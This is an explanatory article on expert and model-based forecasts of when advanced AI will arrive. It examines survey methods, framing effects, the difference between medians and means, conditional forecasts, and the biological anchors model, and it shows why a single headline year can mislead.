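# Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how far a single date can be trusted

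## What does a forecast of when AI will arrive actually state?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. These forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, mathematical models of AI progress, and the personal judgement of people who build or study AI. Companies, governments and research funders use them to decide how soon to prepare for machines that could do most human work. A complete timeline gives a probability for every year, but most readers see only one year.

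In 2026 those single years ranged from 2027 into the next century. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates sharply closer (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its main new evidence came from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, which estimated that progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. OpenAI's researchers found only a small speed-up at their own company on a similar measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) covered both findings and added that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect the danger in a few years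 rather than a few months.

Other groups give later dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes the February 2026 figures from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy institute RAND, cites the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023.

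| Forecaster | What would have to arrive | Date given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly 12 to 18 months away | NDTV |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
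| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skill | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

No two rows describe the same event. The last two come from the same survey and still lie 69 years apart.

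### The event behind the date

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches skilled people across most or all cognitive work. The forecast date depends on the exact definition. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The researchers' survey used a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It used full automation of labor (FAOL) for the point when every occupation could be fully automated.

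80,000 Hours points out that the Metaculus definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It requires general robotic ability, which lags behind the rest of AI, so meeting it may be harder than doing remote office jobs. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a model might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A reader who wants to know when AI will be able to do office work therefore can't tell whether 2033 is too early or too late.

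The AI Futures Project has largely given up the word AGI, except as a loose name for a bundle of narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets them out:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can automate the rest of AI research as well. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI.
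- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. By the project's definition, the AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Unlike other terms, "transformative AI" is defined by its consequences. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Someone would have to look at the economy, probably years later, to confirm that such a system had arrived, because no laboratory test could do so.

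According to Sarma and colleagues, using the same definition would remove some of the spread between forecasts, but substantial disagreement would remain. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, made separate forecasts that differ widely, as described below.

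### Why a clear definition may still not fix the year

In 2022, surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, and a year later they said 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI may already have met the condition in 2023 and had definitely met it by 2024. So even in hindsight, the date when AI achieved this simple, clearly defined task is uncertain by about a year.

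Larger milestones are harder to judge, partly because AI abilities develop unevenly. Turner called them "spiky" in his NDTV interview. He regarded AI as already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still lacking in aspects of common sense. If a definition requires AI to do "virtually all tasks", someone has to decide which tasks, and how many, it can fail at and still qualify.

The date also depends on the kind of evidence used. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google falls well short of what benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, someone who judges by benchmarks and someone who judges by office work could watch the same model and date the arrival of advanced AI to different years. The SAR definition is also hard to apply because it depends on what a company *would* prefer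 to do with its staff, which outsiders can't observe until the company acts on it.

Some events also don't happen at a single moment. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, has no exact starting time, as the newsletter thezvi noted in November 2026. The term is still useful for a period that has clearly begun in earnest, but its start can't be dated very precisely.

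### The curve and its summary numbers

Suppose that the event is clear enough. Call the year of its arrival T. A timeline is then a curve that gives, for each year t, the probability that the event has happened by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve can only rise or stay level. The date at which it reaches a given probability is called a quantile, or percentile. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by the 10th percentile and a 90% chance by the 90th. The median is the 50th percentile, with even odds of arrival before or after it. The mode is the most likely year, where the curve climbs fastest. The mean is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probability.

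For a symmetrical, single-peaked curve these three numbers coincide. Curves for AI are rarely symmetrical, since an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive earlier than today but can arrive centuries late. The result is a long right tail. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their individual forecasts for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
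|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men work together and were forecasting the same milestone. Their early dates fall within five months, but their late dates span 40 years. Lifland's median is under three years after his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is nearly 41 years after his median.

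A forecast's tail of late dates barely affects the median but can make the mean much later. For example, if a forecaster puts 90% on 2031 and 10% on 2331, the median and the mode are both 2031. The mean is 0.9 × 2031 + 0.1 × 2331 = 2061, a year to which the forecaster gave no probability. If the 10% were on 3031 instead, the mean would be 2131 and the median would still be 2031.

"Never" breaks the mean altogether. The average wait from today, t₀, equals the area between the curve and the line at 100%:

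mean of T = t₀ + ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to infinity

If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that advanced AI never arrives, the cumulative probability curve levels off at 95%. The gap of 5 percentage points between the curve and 100% then continues forever, so the area above the curve, which gives the mean wait, is infinite. Any chance of "never" above zero has the same effect. The forecaster can still give a mean date for the cases in which AI does arrive, but that mean leaves out the chance that it never does. The median remains finite as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

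### What one forecaster's distribution looks like

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, has published enough figures to sketch his forecast as a curve. On 30 December 2025 he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, by which he seems to have meant AGI or something close to it, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Both figures appear in the AI Futures Project post that introduced its new model. In January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

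Together, these figures give a probability of about 41% for the four years from 2027 to 2030, or roughly 10 percentage points a year. The next two decades together get 44%, or a little over 2 percentage points a year. Even the most likely single year in such a distribution would probably be wrong.

His range for superintelligence was far wider. Readers of his forecast of 26 January 2026 have quoted its 10th percentile as 2027 and its 90th as 2195. The later figure is consistent with the 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 if he gives at least a 4% chance to AGI arriving by then but superintelligence coming after 2195 or never. The project's model allows for this kind of delay. In some simulations, rapid self-improvement stalls and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The modellers also concede that reality is more likely to diverge from the model the further ahead they run it. It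 seems best to read 2195 as about a one in ten chance that superintelligence comes extremely late or never, and to attach no weight to the year itself.

That last tenth alone makes the mean useless as a date. Even if the other 90% of the probability fell on the day of the forecast, a 10% chance of arrival after 2195 would put the mean no earlier than the end of 2042, twelve years after his median for AGI.

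Newspapers reported little of this. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which also ran in the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline and that the new forecast set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian's version and similar stories elsewhere had compared an old mode with a different kind of number, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ noticeably from the median of the model's results. The project also objected that the papers had attributed to Kokotajlo a figure from its website that was based on Lifland's inputs, and that some had implied the group was once confident of 2027, when its stated view was that it "cannot confidently predict a specific year".

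The group had made the confusion easy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. The team kept the scenario at 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and the post suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. That is a fair description, but people are more likely to repeat the year in a title than a note about percentiles.

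A planner who saw only "2034" would miss the one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by 2027, which is the reason to prepare early. The planner would also miss the one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond 2195, and so would see no reason to keep a plan that still works if superintelligence doesn't arrive.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many timelines hold only if nobody applies the brakes. The August forecasts in the table above are, in the words of Lifland and colleagues, "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast also has to allow for the chance that companies or governments do slow things down:

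P(by t) = P(no slowdown) × P(by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by t, given a slowdown)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 50% chance of advanced AI arriving before 2028 if development runs freely, and a 10% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If the forecaster puts the chance of such a slowdown at 30%, the unconditional chance of arrival before 2028 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. The same beliefs about the technology therefore give a median of the end of 2027 if development runs freely, and a later median once the possibility of a slowdown is included.

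The condition also affects what would count as a mistake. Lifland and colleagues use their November forecast to argue for a pause in frontier AI development. If that pause happened and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. People who accept the same condition can still disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no effort to slow down.

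### Arrival and spread

A system can exist in a laboratory for years before it changes how most people work, so Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in the Irish Examiner story, expects "enormous inertia in the real world" to delay complete societal change.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor probably doesn't show how long researchers expect that delay to be. As 80,000 Hours notes, occupations are bundles of tasks, so it isn't obvious why automating every occupation should come so much later than outperforming people at every task. Respondents may have imagined jobs that stay human by choice, such as the priesthood, or may not have considered the two questions together.

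Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped to write *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of AGI separately from its spread through the workforce. He has defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and put 25% on its arrival by 2027. In his central scenario, to which he gave 50%, AI is doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. A commenter on the blog multiplied his figures for arrival and spread, and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. That is a little too low, because it leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and spreads immediately. Still, someone planning for unemployment would need a very different number from his forecast than someone planning for laboratory security.

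## How do surveys turn researchers' opinions into a year?

The years 2047 and 2116 in the first table above both come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each made up of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so no respondent had to name 2047 or 2116. Some of these steps can move the result by decades, while others hardly affect it.

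### Who answers

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the project added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Adding venues therefore probably didn't cause the large change in dates between 2022 and 2023.

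AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several steps to keep people with strong views from dominating the sample. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the project offered payment and sent many reminders. About 15% of those invited took part. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues in the FAQ that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that implies a response rate of around 10% for a mailing this large.

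A normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample, so AI Impacts also compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner than others did. Had they all responded, the forecast date would have been earlier. Women were 66% as likely to respond, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, which limits the possible error. These comparisons can't show whether people with short timelines were more willing to answer than others in the same group. AI Impacts did find that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer about the risk of human extinction as everyone else, but that check didn't cover arrival dates.

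For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. These figures come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, which covered the results when AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws its names from. If the missing researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, the published dates are too late, but nobody has measured by how much. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

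### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts randomly splits its respondents in half. It asks one half how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be reached by three dates, which for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are 10, 20 and 40 years away. Someone with a settled opinion would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

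The respondents didn't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians for HLMI:

| Respondents who had to supply years | Respondents who had to supply probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

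People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance typically said 20. People asked for the probability at 20 years typically said 30%, and they didn't reach 50% until 40 years. After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues got a 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The headline year could therefore have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the wording. The published 2047 combines the two.

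This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by asking the same question in a different way. It went in the same direction in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it also appears for individual jobs. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them gave 2043 or earlier.

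The effect of wording is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. That drop still seems to reflect a real change of opinion, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. The survey is therefore better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when HLMI will arrive.

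### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three points don't show what a respondent believes about the years in between, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers to fill the gaps. Gamma distributions are a standard family of curves for waiting times, starting at zero with a long right tail. Each has two adjustable numbers, one that sets the curve's shape and one that stretches it along the time axis.

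Sometimes the curve fits the answers closely. If a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, a gamma curve that reaches 50% at exactly 20 years can also reach 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at about 53. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three answers. In one case that Adamczewski found, a respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

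The cause was partly how AI Impacts measured fit. It squared the differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats an error of 5 percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Near the ends of the scale, 5 points can be the difference between a real possibility and almost none. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

He then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points, and the combined forecast barely changed. Using other standard families of curves or a better measure of fit also made little difference. He admits that he doesn't fully understand why such large individual errors have so little effect on the combined forecast, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve therefore matters little for estimating what the whole group thinks.

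### Combining the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, AI Impacts averages the probabilities the curves give for each calendar year. Averaging the years instead would let a few enormous answers dominate the result. Among the 2023 respondents who were asked for years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean was about 784,000 years.

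Another option is to take the median probability for each year. Suppose that five researchers put the chance of a milestone by some early date at 0%, 1%, 4%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 4%. For a much later date they might say 5%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, which gives a mean of 74% and a median of 95%. The median follows the majority, so it stays low for longer and then rises faster than the mean, which always gives the minority some weight.

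Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data and reran the 2023 survey with different choices:

| Question | How the curves were combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. The year 2843 shows how far averaging can push back the late end of a forecast. If more than a fifth of respondents give full automation almost no chance of having arrived by a given year, the mean for that year can't reach 80%, even if everyone else is certain that it will have arrived.

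The 26-year difference in the table, from 2047 to 2073, comes mainly from merging the HLMI and FAOL questions, not from using the median. When Adamczewski used the median on the answers to each question separately, each 50% year came out very close to the published one. The choice between mean and median mostly changes the spread around the middle year.

Some other ways of pooling probabilities give more weight to extreme answers. One takes the geometric mean of the odds. If two people say 0.1% and 10%, their ordinary average is about 5%, while this method gives about 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use it here because, for almost any year, many of the respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero. He was very unsure that the median was better than the mean.

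Adamczewski was much more confident that a summary should show how far the respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' own graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the *average* opinion, and it narrows as more people respond. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. If a report has room for only one sentence, he would rather give two dates than one: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

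### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for surveys up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio. The first report on the 2022 survey gave 2059 for HLMI. The table leaves out a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who changed the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing the 2019 results directly with the others because the answers are so sensitive to wording.

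The HLMI date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, and then another five years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less over the same period. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them.

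A modest change in average opinion can move a forecast date a long way when the probability curve rises slowly. On the 2023 curve for HLMI, the probability climbs from 20% to 50% in 16 years, so a change of one percentage point moves the date by about half a year. On the curve for FAOL, the same climb takes 59 years, so one point moves the date by about two years. This may be why the FAOL date has swung more than the HLMI date, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023.

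Readers mostly hear about the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts has sometimes reported only the HLMI date too. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) announced that year's HLMI date and noted that leaving out the FAOL answers made it biased.

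### Why would all jobs take 56 years longer than all tasks?

Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The researchers who ran the surveys call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause. The 2023 answers rule out some explanations.

Among respondents who had to supply years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 for full automation of labor (FAOL), so the gap existed before anyone fitted or averaged curves. Differences between the respondents can't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

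Both questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, so their answers weren't supposed to reflect slow adoption by businesses or jobs that stay human by choice either. Some respondents probably ignored these instructions, but that would explain the gap only if they did so much more often for occupations than for tasks.

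The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question didn't. A respondent who feared a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But this effect would have to be very large to explain the gap between the two forecasts. On the 2023 curves, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, when FAOL is still below 20%. If respondents regarded the two milestones as the same event, and thought a major disruption would rule it out by 2047, they would have to see a 60% chance of such a disruption to bring 50% down to 20%, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It's hard to believe that most AI researchers expect a disruption that severe within 24 years.

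That leaves question order as the most plausible explanation. Before asking about FAOL, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen, so they reached FAOL with a specific, very hard job in mind. No such questions preceded the HLMI question, and "every task" may have made respondents think of typical tasks rather than the one hardest to automate. A direct test would be to ask about FAOL without the preceding questions and see whether respondents give an earlier date, but the published results don't include one.

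Even if this explanation is right, the later date may still be better, because thinking about the hardest case is a sensible way to forecast when machines will be able to do *everything*. But the 2023 survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date a little, though it assumes steady progress and each answer covers only one field.

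The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has shrunk in years but grown relative to the remaining wait. In 2016, FAOL was forecast to be 120 years away and HLMI 45, a ratio of 2.7. At the end of 2024, FAOL was forecast to be 74 years away and HLMI 18, a ratio of about four. The smaller gap therefore isn't a sign that researchers are resolving the contradiction.

Adamczewski arrives at 2073 by treating the two questions as different wordings of one. This stops readers from picking whichever date suits them, but few respondents may believe in 2073, since it lies between two groups of answers that are far apart. A planner would do better to consider both dates and conclude that researchers don't have a stable opinion on when machines will be able to do all human work.

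### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys the same people every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people chosen for their proven record on short-range forecasting questions. For comparison, the institute also surveys members of the public, around 1,400 according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

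The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell a change of opinion from a change in the sample. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, some changed their minds, and the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

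LEAP also handles vague milestones differently. No instrument can measure whether AGI exists, so for some questions the panelists forecast what the panel itself will say in the future. The institute can later check the forecast by having the panel vote. But readers can easily mistake a forecast about the panel's opinions for a forecast about AI.

That happened with one of the panel's first results. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But the institute had actually asked the experts to predict what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that reality most resembled each scenario.

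The average answer can be very different from the probability of the scenario. Suppose every expert was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The average answer would be 23%, although no expert saw any chance that most of the panel would choose it. Now suppose every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one would. The average would again be 23%, so readers can't work out the probability of the scenario from the average.

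A reader pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the new wording.

Ordinary polls can be misread in a similar way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Together, 46% of a small sample chose one of those two answers. That doesn't mean researchers see a 46% chance of AGI by late 2028, because the poll didn't record how sure they were.

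### Working out LEAP's date for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists directly about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same post instead requires the system to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher in one respect, so readers who rely on the footnote could be picturing a later event.

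The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that will happen if it does. This time the first answer is an actual probability, though it measures the chance that the panel will agree rather than the chance that AGI will exist. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

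It would be wrong to report 2050 as the year by which experts see even odds of AGI. That date applies only if the panel does agree before 2100. To include the 20% chance that it doesn't, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance in 2050 is only 40%. For it to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, and so, if the curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065, the date is about halfway between those years:

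2050 + (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) × 15 = 2057.5

The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. The overall 75% date must be between 2065 and 2100, but the published figures don't narrow that range.

Even 2057 is a rough estimate, because the 80% and the years are separate medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give a 95% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, and a 20% chance that, if so, it will have agreed by 2050. The second gives 80% and 50%. The third gives 30% and 90%, perhaps because she thinks that AGI will come soon or not at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. If the most confident members also expected AGI soonest, multiplying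 the medians would give the right answer. To check 2057, the institute would have to multiply each expert's own answers and then take the median.

LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with those from the AI Impacts surveys. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's AGI should therefore arrive earlier, yet LEAP's experts put it at around 2057, while the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042. One possible reason is that LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress. LEAP's question also requires a product on the market and a majority vote, either of which could come years after the technology. Its definition of AGI goes through every occupation, as the FAOL question does, which may have made the experts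 think of the hardest jobs.

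## How do forecasting models produce a year, and where does judgement enter them?

A forecasting model has to calculate a year, whereas a researcher answering a survey can name one without giving reasons. The modeller takes a quantity that has been growing steadily, sets the level at which advanced AI would arrive, and works out when the trend will reach it. The trend usually comes from data, but the level is usually somebody's judgement, because nobody has built the AI in question yet.

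### Biological anchors

The landmark model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a company would be able to afford that much. Scott Alexander went back over her method in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It needs four estimates:

1. How much computation the training will take. Cotra used biology as a guide. Some of her "anchors" started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks that the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animals' brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.
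2. How fast computation will get cheaper.
3. How fast companies will increase their spending on it.
4. How fast researchers will learn to get the same result from less computation, which forecasters call algorithmic progress.

The first estimate is almost entirely judgement. The other three start from past trends, though someone still has to decide which data to use and how long the trend will last. Multiplying the last three together gives the yearly growth in "effective" computation. If that growth is a factor g, and the training needs N times as much as the largest AI of 2020, the wait is

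years = log N ÷ log g

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, so N is 10¹². Crox (see below) found that Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the wait is 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 21.6 years, which gives 2041. Cotra's own central date was in the 2050s, because she spread her estimate over several anchors and didn't assume spending could grow at the same rate forever.

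### Good on spending, bad on algorithms

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had roughly foreseen the boom in data centres. She had left out the lengthening of training runs, but her larger error was about algorithms. She had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective computation had therefore grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 she had expected.

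The simple formula shows how much each correction matters:

| Yearly growth | Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times, as forecast | 21.6 years | 2041 |
| 8.3 times, with only the algorithmic rate corrected | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| 10.7 times, as measured | 11.7 years | 2031 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed would move the first of these dates by less than two years and the last by about one. The growth rate mattered far more than the strange anchors, which critics had mostly attacked. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into that version, the date for AGI came out as 2030 instead of 2043.

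Cotra's 30% came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress towards a transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly. Later research suggested that progress is actually slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. The measured rate was therefore already too low, and her adjustment lowered it further. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

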